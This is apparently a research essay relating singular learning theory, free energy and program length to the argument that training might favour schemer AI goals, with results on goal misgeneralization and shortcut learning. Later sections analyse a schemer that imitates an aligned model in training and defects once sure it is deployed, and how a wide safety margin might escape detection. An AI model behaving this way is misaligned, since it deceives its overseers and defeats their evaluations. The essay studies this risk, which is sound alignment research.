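Skalse argues more broadly that the prior and the map from parameters to functions together determine how a Bayesian learner generalises. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either. Skalse thinks low λ is probably associated with simple functions in neural networks, but regards this as a separate fact about networks that does not follow from the theory.

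Murfet replied in the comments that λ and program length measure different things. Program length measures the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right. By the volume law, the refinement at sample n takes about λ/n nats, or 0.00005 nats at the millionth sample if λ = 50. The prior volume of the whole region around a solution affects only the bounded term of the free energy. λ therefore doesn't include the information needed to find that region, which seems closer to program length.

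Murfet also separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how models with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. The theory reduces this to why networks have low loss and low λ on such data (along with a further quantity, the singular fluctuation), but does not explain why they do. Skalse replied that the lack of this explanation was exactly the criticism.

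Another commenter gave a reason to expect the two measures to agree in networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and the learner has four. The learner can switch off the spare unit in several ways, and this extra freedom lowers λ. So a network has a lower λ on data that a smaller network could have produced. As Skalse pointed out, this helps with real data only if small networks describe the world well.

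### A bound that allows the inputs to change

Program length depends on a function's behaviour on every input, whereas λ depends on the inputs that appear in training. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound for Bayesian learning in networks that is closer to Solomonoff's theory in this respect, because it doesn't assume that inputs keep coming from the same distribution. For example, the bound still applies if a classifier sees animals outdoors for a while and then only indoors.

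The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights and predicts N yes-or-no labels, updating after each one. Let w* be any setting of the weights, to serve as a reference solution. In bits,

total expected loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total expected loss of w*

C(w*, ε) is the number of bits needed to describe w* to within a freely chosen tolerance ε. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box's volume in which the network's log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input.

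The evidence averages the probability of the labels over the whole box, so dropping everything outside the matching region can only lower it. Coding the N labels with any parameter in that region takes at most Nε more bits than coding them with w*, and the region fills a fraction 2^(−C) of the box. The learner's code is therefore at most C + Nε bits longer than the code based on w*. If C is 1,000 bits and the tolerance ε is 0.001, the difference is at most 1,100 bits over 100,000 predictions, in whatever order the inputs arrive.

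This bound guarantees less about new situations than it may appear to. The reference has to predict well indoors too, or its own loss makes the bound large. The bound also limits only the total, so the learner could incur most of the 1,100 bits just after the move indoors. Finally, the bound applies to a learner that keeps seeing correct labels and updating, which a deployed network with fixed weights does not do.

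### Agreement on every input makes the description longer

The volume that defines λ contains every parameter whose average divergence from the true label probabilities, over the training inputs, is below ε. Bushnaq's volume contains only parameters that agree with w* on all inputs. If w* is exactly right, any parameter that meets Bushnaq's condition also has an average divergence of at most ε, so Bushnaq's volume cannot be the larger. A smaller volume means a longer description, so C is then at least as long as the description based on average training loss.

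Bushnaq's post argues that C would presumably be smaller, because a solution that generalises to new kinds of input must also generalise to familiar ones, but not the reverse. The premise is correct, but it implies that fewer parameter settings qualify, which makes C larger.

Part of the extra length comes from inputs that training never includes. Suppose a network's prediction depends on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always zero in training. The training loss doesn't depend on w₂, so λ = 1/2. Bushnaq's condition restricts w₂ as tightly as w₁, because x₂ could be nonzero on later inputs.

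The rest comes from requiring each log-probability to be close, which makes C longer even when the inputs never change. Moving a weight slightly changes the log-probabilities in proportion to the movement, but it changes the average divergence only in proportion to the square of the movement. The volume of weights that meet the log-probability condition therefore shrinks at least as fast as ε^(2λ), while the volume that meets the average-loss condition shrinks as ε^λ. With the best choice of ε, the bound on the learner's excess loss grows at least as fast as 2λ log N, twice the rate in Watanabe's formula.

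The coin from the first section has no inputs, so only this second effect applies. For a true bias of 0.7 and 1,000 tosses, the best tolerance is about 0.0014 bits. The bias can then be off by only 0.0003, and the bound allows an excess of about 12 bits, while the learner's expected excess is about 4 bits.

### Can a network stand in for a universal computer?

Bushnaq also proves a bound of the same form for a learner that averages over programs with limited time and memory. There, program length takes the place of C. This raises the question of how much it would cost to replace one learner with the other, and Bushnaq states two conjectures:

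- Programs can stand in for networks. A learner that averages over programs predicts about as well as any network solution w*, with an excess of C(w*, ε) plus the length of a program describing the architecture, apart from small errors due to finite precision.
- Networks can stand in for programs. A learner that averages over network weights predicts about as well as any program, with an excess of that program's length plus the cost of describing the universal computer in the network's weights, apart from a similar tolerance term.

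If both held, choosing a network over a universal computer would be little more than choosing a different programming language. Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any precision.

The second conjecture fails for many architectures. Polynomials count as networks under the definition used here, but cannot simulate a universal computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, and Bushnaq at first thought this would be enough. An earlier sketch, *proof idea slt to ait*, was meant to prove that Bayesian learning in transformers or recurrent networks was equivalent to a bounded form of Solomonoff's method. It now carries a note that it contains many mistakes and that the later post replaces it.

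Bushnaq explains the difficulty in the comments on *From SLT to AIT*. Short programs are so probable on a universal computer because the random bits after the program ends can take any value. If a transformer stores one bit of a program in each of many neurons, a short program leaves some neurons unused, and these must not disturb the computation. A strongly negative bias keeps an unused neuron switched off, so its other weights can vary widely. But if the bias has a range symmetric around zero, specifying that it is negative takes at least one bit per unused neuron.

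In Bushnaq's attempts, the program's length ended up multiplied by a factor greater than one. This is much worse than an added constant, because the excess grows with the length of the program. With a factor of 1.5, a 10,000-bit program would count as 15,000 bits.

The same difficulty appears in a result about small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can run any program, with weights limited to a fixed set of values. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. The smallest total weight size among such networks that compute f, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight, approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight's position in a large matrix carries information. If the formula held exactly,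 about 50,000 nonzero weights would be enough for a function whose shortest program is a million bits long.

Engineers routinely penalise large weights, and in principle this penalty could act as a preference for short programs. But the theorem concerns only the smallest network, while Bayesian learning depends on how many networks compute each function. Musat considered larger and larger networks with weights drawn independently at random. Either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare, or almost no network ever produced any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still give a sensible distribution over programs.

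### A sampler inside the Solomonoff distribution

Troiani and Murfet prove a result close to Bushnaq's first conjecture, without limits on time or memory. They started from the two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues. They construct a sampler that imitates Bayesian learning in a given model class, then apply dominance.

The sampler must work for any number of samples, without knowing that number or the data. A fixed grid of parameters would fail, because an error of 0.001 nats per sample adds up to 1,000 nats over a million samples. The sampler instead chooses its parameter more and more precisely as it goes:

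1. It starts with a cube that contains the whole parameter space.
2. Before printing sample t, it divides the current cube into smaller cubes and picks one at random, in proportion to the prior. It repeats this until no parameter in the cube gives a log-probability more than 1/t² away from that of the centre.
3. It draws sample t from the distribution at the centre of the cube and prints it.

The errors 1, 1/4, 1/9, ... add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the sampler runs. The probability that the sampler prints a particular dataset is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence.

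In one example, the model has two parameters between 0 and 1, but only their sum affects the predictions. The sampler draws the first sample from the centre of the whole square of possible parameter values, and the second from the centre of a random quarter. For the third, it uses a square with sides of 1/8. By the millionth sample, the sides are 2^(−39).

Suppose that ℓ bits are enough to describe the sampler, including the model class and the prior. By dominance, the Solomonoff code length in nats satisfies

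−log M(data) ≤ Fₙ + ℓ log 2 + π²/6

where Fₙ is the free energy. The last two terms do not depend on the data or on n. If the conditions of Watanabe's theorem also hold, one can replace Fₙ with his formula, and λ log n appears in an upper bound on the Solomonoff code length. The construction requires that a program can compute the model's probabilities and the prior, that the probabilities change smoothly enough with the parameters, and that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability.

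### Why the inequality runs one way

The Solomonoff code can be far shorter than the free energy, and the theorem does not rule this out. Suppose the true distribution belongs to the model class and a 300-bit program computes it. The Solomonoff code can use this program directly, so it is at most about 300 bits longer than a code based on the true distribution. The network has to learn its parameters from the data, which adds λ log n nats to its code length. With λ = 50 and a million samples, that is 691 nats, or about 1,000 bits. At a trillion samples it is about 2,000 bits, while the Solomonoff code's extra length is still at most about 300 bits.

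Since the gap grows without limit, no constant makes the reverse inequality hold for every true distribution. A fixed λ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed program length. As data accumulate, the program's length stays the same, but the network's description gets longer because its parameters must be specified more precisely.

Such a gap requires the true parameters to be unusual. If they were drawn at random from the prior, the probability that the Solomonoff code is at least k bits shorter than the free energy would be at most 2^(−k). This follows from Markov's inequality, because the probabilities M gives to datasets of a fixed size add up to at most one. A coin with a bias of 0.7 is unusual because a short program can produce all the digits of the bias. If the digits were random, no short program could produce them, and the Solomonoff code would have to learn the bias from the tosses,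 as the Bayesian code does.

Truths that lower λ are often unusual. In the three-parameter linear network of the first section, the zero function has the lowest λ, but random weights almost never produce it exactly. Free energy and the Solomonoff code can therefore differ most for the simple truths that simplicity arguments are about.

### Codes designed for transformers

Changing the prior can bring a network's code length closer to program length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (ICLR 2026) proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for transformers. For any dataset, the shortest two-part message under such a code is at most a constant longer than the best message based on a program that fits the transformer's time and memory limits. As those limits increase, the message length approaches the best that any program could achieve, up to a constant.

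The proof uses a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Most of the weights form an interpreter, and the program is stored in learned tokens placed before the input. The prior gives each program of length ℓ a codeword of ℓ bits and gives all other weights zero probability. This shows that an optimal code exists, but only because the preference for short programs is built into the prior.

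A second construction uses a more ordinary prior, in which each weight comes from an adjustable mixture of bell curves. The layers share their weights, and the message describes a distribution over weights instead of one exact setting. Tokens beyond the end of the program do not affect the computation, so their weights can keep their prior distribution and add nothing to the message's length. Bushnaq could not leave these weights completely free with a uniform prior on an ordinary transformer. When the construction stores the program in the feed-forward layers instead of the tokens, the bound on the description length grows with the square of the program's length.

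The paper tested the second code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All the models fitted the training data perfectly, so the paper evaluated them on strings of lengths that were not in that data.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of the weights (bits) | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | – | 56.4% |
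| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Built by the compiler | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The compiled solution scored far better on the objective, with a description about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights did not reach it. In a smaller experiment, the mixture prior collapsed into a single bell curve during training, which may partly explain the failure. Gradient descent may therefore not find a short program even when the prior favours one.

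### What carries over to arguments about goals

Limits on what short programs can do also apply to networks. Suppose the Solomonoff code for some data is 10,000 bits long, and a description of the architecture, the prior and the sampler takes 2,000 bits. The free energy is then at least about 7,998 bits, whatever λ is. The Levin bound sets a similar limit for functions with long programs. Neither result guarantees that a simple function fills a large share of parameter space. A commenter on Skalse's post made this point with polynomial models, which satisfy the bound but generalise badly.

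The simplicity argument for schemers depends on that missing guarantee to get from a shorter program to a higher posterior probability. Troiani and Murfet's inequality cannot provide this guarantee, because the inequality compares two codes for the same data. A schemer and an aligned model that behave identically in training produce the same data, so the inequality does not distinguish between them.

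If Bushnaq's second conjecture held without the extra factor, it would help, but only up to a constant. That constant, like the length of a translator between programming languages, could outweigh a small difference between two goals. With a factor of 1.5, a 10,000-bit program could count as up to about 15,000 bits, so the conjecture would not reliably rank it ahead of a 12,000-bit program. Two models that share all their knowledge and differ only in their goals would be much closer in length than these two programs.

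Ranking programs by λ can also give the opposite order to ranking them by length. Repeating a computation and taking a majority vote makes a program longer but can lower its λ. Which of two goals a Bayesian learner would favour depends on the volumes of the two solutions in the actual architecture, so showing that one goal has a shorter program is not enough to establish that the learner would favour it.

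## What free energy says when two goals fit the training data equally well

A schemer that copies an aligned model perfectly in training has the same loss as that model on every training sample. The loss term of the free energy, which decides most comparisons once there is enough data, therefore cancels out. The posterior then depends on the remaining λ log n, log log n and bounded terms.

### Odds at equal loss

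Take two separate regions of parameter space, U and V, whose best parameters make the same predictions on every training input. Watanabe's formula, turned back into a probability, gives the evidence for U:

Z(U) ≈ c(U) · e^(−nLₙ) · n^(−λ(U)) · (log n)^(m(U)−1)

Here c(U) collects everything that stays bounded, including the effect of the prior near the solution. The evidence for V has the same form and the same loss Lₙ, so the posterior odds are

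p(U)/p(V) ≈ [c(U)/c(V)] · n^(λ(V)−λ(U)) · (log n)^(m(U)−m(V))

If U has the lower learning coefficient, the odds in its favour grow without limit, as n to the power of the λ gap.

By contrast, a prior based on program length gives a program of k bits the weight 2^(−k). Updating on data multiplies this weight by the probability the program assigns to the data. This multiplier is the same for programs that make the same predictions, so a program that is one bit shorter than another with the same predictions is twice as probable before any data arrive and remains so after any number of samples.

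A program's bits specify it completely, but a weight that affects predictions must be specified more precisely as the number of data points n grows, to within about 1/√n. Each time the data quadruple, the acceptable range of such a weight halves, so the description length of a region with ten more of these weights than its rival grows by ten bits more. The inequality that Troiani and Murfet proved includes both a fixed number of bits for describing the sampler and a λ log n term for learning the parameters.

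The two models must make the same predictions here, not just have the same average loss. Suppose two models have the same population loss but disagree on one sample in a million, and each is equally likely to do better by a nat when they disagree. A trillion samples then include about a million disagreements, which typically leave one model about 1,000 nats ahead by chance. This lead grows as √n, which is faster than log n. Watanabe's theorem excludes such ties through its condition on sampling noise, which *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) calls relatively finite variance. Under this condition, parameters that tie for best must predict identically. The reinforcement learning theorem in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* needs a similar condition, which may fail at a degenerate local minimum that is not a global one.

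### Fifty bits or fifty parameters

Carlsmith estimated that a simpler pointer could save a schemer at most 50 bits, and counted these as 50 parameters out of a trillion. Both 50 bits and 50 parameters are a negligible share of capacity, but they have very different effects on the posterior.

Fifty bits change the odds by a fixed factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, or 34.7 nats. Fifty parameters that each need a precise value add 1/2 apiece to λ, for a gap of 25. After a trillion samples, that gap amounts to 25 × 27.6, or about 691 nats, and the odds are 10³⁰⁰ to one. Each parameter then adds about 20 bits to the description length, instead of one. The last column of the table shows the penalty to the simpler solution if its loss were higher by a billionth of a nat per sample.

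| Samples | Advantage of 50 bits (nats) | Advantage of 50 precise parameters (nats) | Cost of a 10⁻⁹ loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34.7 | 345 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 34.7 | 518 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 34.7 | 691 | 1,000 |
| 10 trillion | 34.7 | 748 | 10,000 |

So one twenty-billionth of a model's parameters can decide an ideal Bayesian posterior, and a difference in simplicity shouldn't be dismissed just because it involves a small share of the model's capacity. But an equally tiny difference in fit can reverse the result. An average gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per sample could come from one extra nat of loss on one sample in a billion. A trillion samples would include about a thousand of these, enough to cancel the advantage of 50 parameters. About 35 such samples would cancel an advantage of 50 bits. The simplicity of a schemer's goal would matter at this scale only if the schemer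 imitated the aligned model almost flawlessly.

The right unit depends on how a network stores the pointer. If each bit of the pointer is the sign of a weight, and the weight works equally well anywhere in the positive or negative half of its range, choosing the sign adds one bit to the description length at any sample size and doesn't change λ. If the pointer is a direction in the network's activation space, and the training loss rises smoothly as the direction moves away from its best value, each coordinate needs more precision as data accumulate. Carlsmith's toy database of numbered concepts resembles the first case. A network trained by small adjustments to continuous weights could store the pointer either way.

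Near-ties are easier to find in small datasets. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of reward models, which learn to score a chatbot's answers from human comparisons and may pick up simple rules such as "longer answers are better". Such a rule has lower free energy than a real grasp of quality if it fits the comparisons about as well. With 100,000 comparisons and a λ that is lower by 25, the rule's loss can be up to about 0.003 nats per comparison higher.

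### A coin that always lies at the right-hand end

The coin game shows how two goals can fit the training data equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin after training. Their agents still dodged the obstacles competently but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The following toy case is only an illustration and leaves out nearly everything about those agents. Suppose an agent scores each move as

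w₁ × coin + w₂ × right-end

where each feature is 1 if the move leads to that thing and 0 if it doesn't. A move to the coin should score 1. In training the two features always coincide, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and the excess loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

An agent with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 wants only the coin, and one with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 wants only the right-hand end. Both have zero excess loss, as does every mixture on the line between them. The loss rises quadratically with distance from this line and is constant along it, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point on it. The log n and log log n terms are therefore the same for both goals. If the prior is uniform over weights from 0 to 1, then for any number of samples, half of the posterior is on agents that weight the coin more heavily and half is on agents that weight the right-hand end more heavily.

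Statisticians meet the same situation when data cannot identify a quantity. In *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, Gustafson (2020) considers an HIV survey of 787 people with 52 positive tests, 699 negative tests and 36 missing results. People with missing results might differ from the rest. With a neutral prior, the share of them who would have tested positive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, however many people take part. In general, given the identified part of a model, the posterior for the unidentified part equals the prior.

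Data can still help indirectly by ruling out some combinations of weights. If the two weights in the coin example had to lie between 0 and 1 and the data showed that they summed to 1.8, each would have to be at least 0.8. If they summed to 1, each could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The prior can favour one goal strongly. Suppose the prior on each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, similar to the distributions engineers draw starting weights from. If the network represents the coin and the right-hand end equally strongly, the posterior settles near an even mixture, and the coin contributes 0.5 to the score, give or take 0.07. If the network instead represents the right-hand end ten times as strongly, so that this feature has the value 10 instead of 1, a small weight on it is enough to produce a score of 1, and small weights are more probable under the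 prior. The right-hand end then contributes 0.99 on average and the coin only 0.01, give or take 0.1. The agent ends up with a different goal because one feature was more prominent, but the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 in both cases.

The λ log n term does matter if the goals are separate solutions with no path of mixtures between them. Suppose heading right requires setting one parameter precisely, and recognising the coin requires setting five. Then λ is 1/2 for heading right and 5/2 for recognising the coin, so the odds in favour of heading right grow as n². They reach a million to one after a thousand samples and a trillion to one after a million samples.

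The experiments don't establish which picture is more accurate. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a baseline in which the coin was invisible, so an agent could only hit it by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline, which would fit a mixture with some weight on the coin. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data supported colour and shape equally, so the preference for colour came from something else, which could be a λ gap, the prior, or gradient descent. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that have simpler features or supply reward more often.

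### Breaking the tie

A few informative samples change the comparison. Suppose that in the toy case the coin lies away from the right-hand end in a share α of the samples. The excess loss then gains a term of roughly α(w₁ − 1)², the line of ties shrinks to the single point where the agent wants only the coin, and λ rises to 1. An agent that wants only the right-hand end now has an excess loss of α nats per sample, or 20 nats over a thousand samples when α = 2%.

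Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in new levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The toy case would predict a quick switch, so the delay must come from something it omits, such as the difficulty of learning to recognise cheese or the path that training takes.

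*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Such levels never give a training signal against the proxy. The paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is smaller than the error that training tolerates, some acceptable policy will pursue the proxy fully in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and free energy adds a theory of how probable it is.

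Their remedy is an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps producing those levels. In free-energy terms, the two goals then no longer have the same loss. The method needs access to levels that distinguish the two goals, and a reliable reward in those levels. If a schemer defects only when it is certain of being outside training, the adversary would find no levels where it misbehaves, unless developers could build situations convincing enough to fool the schemer.

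*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* estimated LLCs in a simplified version of the cheese maze. The cheese was anywhere on the grid with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the top-left corner. Agents typically passed through three phases. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected cheese that lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The average LLC estimates for these phases were 28, 126 and 329.

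The last two estimates, which differ by about 200, describe training in which the two goals have different regret, so the difference may not be the corner goal's simplicity advantage when both goals fit equally well. If the cheese is always in the corner, both goals are optimal, and the weights that would guide the mouse to cheese elsewhere are free to vary. The LLC of the cheese-seeking policy could then be far lower than 329. Estimating the LLC of both policies on corner-only levels would measure the difference in that case.

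### Behaviour that training never elicits

The same reasoning applies to any weight that affects behaviour only outside training. Such a weight adds nothing to λ, though Bushnaq's volume, which is defined over all inputs, would constrain it. Its posterior equals its prior. If a model misbehaves in deployment when the weight is large, training data can change the probability of that misbehaviour only by changing what the rest of the network does. This is also true of good behaviour in situations that training never covers.

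Behaviour reserved for deployment can still add to the bounded term. If it required 100 otherwise unused weights each to fall within a particular tenth of their range, a uniform prior would give it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would add 230 nats. This amount does not grow with n, but it is large enough to make elaborate machinery unlikely to appear by chance. Reusing machinery that training has already built adds much less, because only the weights that connect it to the new purpose need suitable values. We should therefore expect most unintended behaviour in deployment to consist of trained skills directed at the wrong thing, as with the agents that dodged every obstacle on their way past the coin.

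A schemer's test for whether it is in deployment is an intermediate case, because the test also runs during training. Suppose the schemer adds up the evidence for being deployed and defects when the total exceeds 1. If some training inputs bring the total right up to 1, a slight change in the weights causes a defection in training and raises the loss, so the weights behind the test add to λ. If no training input brings the total above 0.3, all of those weights can shift a little without changing the loss, and they add nothing to λ. A cautious schemer with a wide margin would have a lower λ than one that defects at the first plausible opportunity. The weights behind the reasoning that leads it to behave well in training would still add to λ, since errors there would raise the loss.

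### Whether the large-n formula applies

These odds come from a formula that becomes exact as the data grow while the network stays fixed. The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts this limit but argues that real networks are far from it. The errors in the formula could be exponentially large in the number of parameters at any realistic sample size. The formula also depends on exact degeneracy, which the slightest imperfection in the architecture or the data can destroy. The limiting value of λ would then be close to that of a regular model, apart from small corrections for exact symmetries.

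A single weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the weight, w, has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. It affects the loss in only some training samples, where the excess loss is ½w². The table compares its exact contribution to the free energy after a trillion samples with the λ log n estimate.

| Samples in which the weight matters | Contribution to λ | λ log n (nats) | Exact cost (nats) |
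|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1/2 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| One in a million | 1/2 | 13.8 | 6.7 |
| One in a trillion | 1/2 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weight's exact contribution to the description length falls smoothly as the weight becomes less relevant to training, whereas λ stays at 1/2 until the weight is completely irrelevant, then drops to 0. A pointer that matters in one sample in a million therefore adds about half as much as the formula gives, so the 50 parameters in the earlier example would add about 334 nats instead of 691. The same applies to misbehaviour that training elicits extremely rarely. The weights behind it count in full as the sample size goes to infinity, but they may add almost nothing at any sample size a developer will reach.

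The essay gives two examples of larger failures. In one, networks learn addition modulo a prime with a squared-error loss. Mean-field theory, a different approximation that comes from physics, treats each neuron's weights as random draws from a fixed distribution, and its predictions match experiments. In this approximation, the leading term of the free energy depends on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution. Its coefficient is not a rational number, so it cannot be λ, which must be rational.

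The other example is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two thinner matrices. Singular learning theory gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, most of them decline gradually, roughly as a power law. With an exponent of 0.4, the 1,000th value is 6% of the first and only 0.04% larger than the 1,001st, so no clear point separates the small values from the large ones. According to the essay, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong rate of growth. The essay omits much of the mathematics behind this claim, so the example is less conclusive than the modular addition result, which has experimental support.

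This criticism applies especially to ties between goals. When losses differ, the loss term grows in proportion to n and soon exceeds any error in the smaller terms. When losses are equal, only the log n term can outweigh the bounded term, and it grows very slowly. If the bounded term favours the more complex solution by 1,000 nats and the λ gap is 25, the simpler solution would not catch up until about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a switch between solutions, and treats the importance of the smaller terms as an empirical question. Bushnaq's tentative impression is that the formulas often work tolerably well on finite data.

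The essay's criticism does not apply to free energy itself, because differences in free energy give the posterior odds whether or not λ log n approximates them. The essay also praises experiments by singular learning theorists, because the quantities they measure have a meaning in statistical physics that does not depend on singularities. For example, the LLC estimator measures how fast the complexity part of the free energy grows with log n at one chosen scale.

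The practical difficulty is scale. The factor nβ in the estimator acts as an effective number of samples, so an estimate at nβ = 30 reflects differences in loss of about a thirtieth of a nat. But when comparing two goals after a trillion samples, differences of a trillionth of a nat matter. Researchers would need estimates at many scales between the two. They would also need to add up the contributions to the free energy from the prior onwards, because the growth rate at a single scale leaves out the bounded term.

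## Whether trained networks follow the free energy, and which motivations they acquire

The posterior odds of two goals matter in practice only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. Experiments on small networks give some evidence that it does, but they also include a case where it seems not to.

### Gradient descent as approximate Bayesian sampling

In 2021 Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on classification tasks. They trained many networks on the same examples and recorded how often each function appeared, treating two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on a test set. They also estimated what fraction of the randomly weighted networks that fit the training examples would compute each function. This fraction, a Bayesian posterior probability, correlated strongly with how often gradient descent found the function,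 although smaller differences remained that depended on the training settings.

On this evidence, the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the network rather than from gradient descent. A later paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), shows that the preference can disappear in a chaotic regime, where a small change to the input can change the output completely. Engineers rarely use such settings, but in the extreme case random weights produce every function equally often.

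Experiments that compare functions also could not show whether gradient descent is more likely to produce a schemer or an aligned model if the two answer every test question alike, because they would count as one function.

Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training rather than its end point. They used small autoencoders, which compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. These networks switch between different ways of encoding the input as they train, and the switches were consistent with Bayesian inference. Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that if training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some sample size. The hypothesis doesn't predict when training will jump, or imply that training makes every jump the posterior would make.

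### A general solution that gives way to memorising

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll and colleagues, tests both the jump and its timing. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights make up the task, which stays the same throughout a sequence. The transformer has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

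The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks in advance and used one of them for each sequence. The set contained between 1 and 32,768 tasks, depending on the network, and one further network received a new task every time. There are two good strategies:

- Ridge regression estimates the eight weights from the pairs seen so far, pulling the estimate towards zero. It works on any task, including new ones.
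- The memorising strategy stores all the training tasks and averages them according to how well each explains the pairs so far. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does badly on others.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, or about 154 million sequences. The table shows when each network did best on new tasks and which strategy it resembled at the end of training.

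| Tasks in the training set | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. The networks learned a general strategy, then replaced it with one that works only on the training tasks.

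Free energy offers an explanation. If ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower LLC, the posterior favours it at first and the memorising strategy later. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the finished networks. As expected, the estimate for memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where the detour through ridge began. They plot these estimates but do not give numerical values.

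The comparison is indirect because the LLC for ridge regression comes from the network trained on unlimited tasks, as the networks that only passed through ridge never settled there. But λ depends on the data, so ridge may have a different LLC on a training set of 64 tasks. The LLC estimates for memorisation also levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the full memorising strategy.

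LLC estimates made during training are harder to interpret. In some networks trained on relatively few tasks, the LLC rose sharply at about the time the network began to move away from the ridge solution. With more tasks, the rise was small or absent. Every network's LLC also fell late in training, which may have hidden a rise.

The networks trained on 362 or more tasks are a bigger problem for the Bayesian account, because they reached the ridge solution and stayed there. The memorising strategy has lower loss for any finite number of tasks, so a Bayesian learner that can represent it should eventually adopt it.

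A rough calculation suggests that a Bayesian learner would not have needed a longer run to favour memorisation. At the eighth prediction in a sequence, seven pairs leave one of the eight directions undetermined. With the true noise level, this adds about 4 nats to the message length under ridge regression, while a network that had memorised 362 tasks would usually have identified the right one by then. Writing out 2.65 million weights at 32 bits each takes 59 million nats. After about 15 million sequences, a tenth of the training run, the memorising network would therefore give the shorter message even if describing the ridge network took no nats.

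The network may be unable to implement the memorising strategy for so many tasks. Carroll and colleagues don't rule this out, and smaller networks did stop memorising at slightly lower numbers of tasks. Networks may instead lose their ability to change. In related experiments by Hoogland and colleagues, many internal weights collapsed towards zero late in training, which could make further development difficult. Or gradient descent may depart from Bayesian learning here.

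If either of the last two explanations is right, a trained network can keep a simple solution long after the posterior would have shifted to another. In this experiment the simple solution is the better one, but if it were a misaligned shortcut, the same delay would mean that the crossover formula underestimates how much data developers need.

### Shortcuts and the amount of data

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the crossover. Their networks classified coloured handwritten digits by whether each digit was at least 5. In one version of the task, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Colour is the simpler feature, but a network that uses only colour has a loss of at least 0.56 nats per image.

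In another version, the shape gave the right answer 85% of the time and colour alone was useless. Each image also had a pattern in its last column of pixels that showed whether red meant "5 or more" or the opposite. A network that learned the 100 arbitrary patterns could combine colour and pattern to get the answer right every time.

To measure how complex a feature is, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative. As they enlarged the training set, they added up the excess loss on new examples until the networks had learned the feature. For a Bayesian learner, this sum is about λ log n, so the method measures something close to the complexity part of the free energy. They predicted that a network trained on N images would use the feature with the smallest complexity plus N times loss. For example, if shape took 500 nats more to learn than colour, the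 network should switch from colour to shape at about 890 images.

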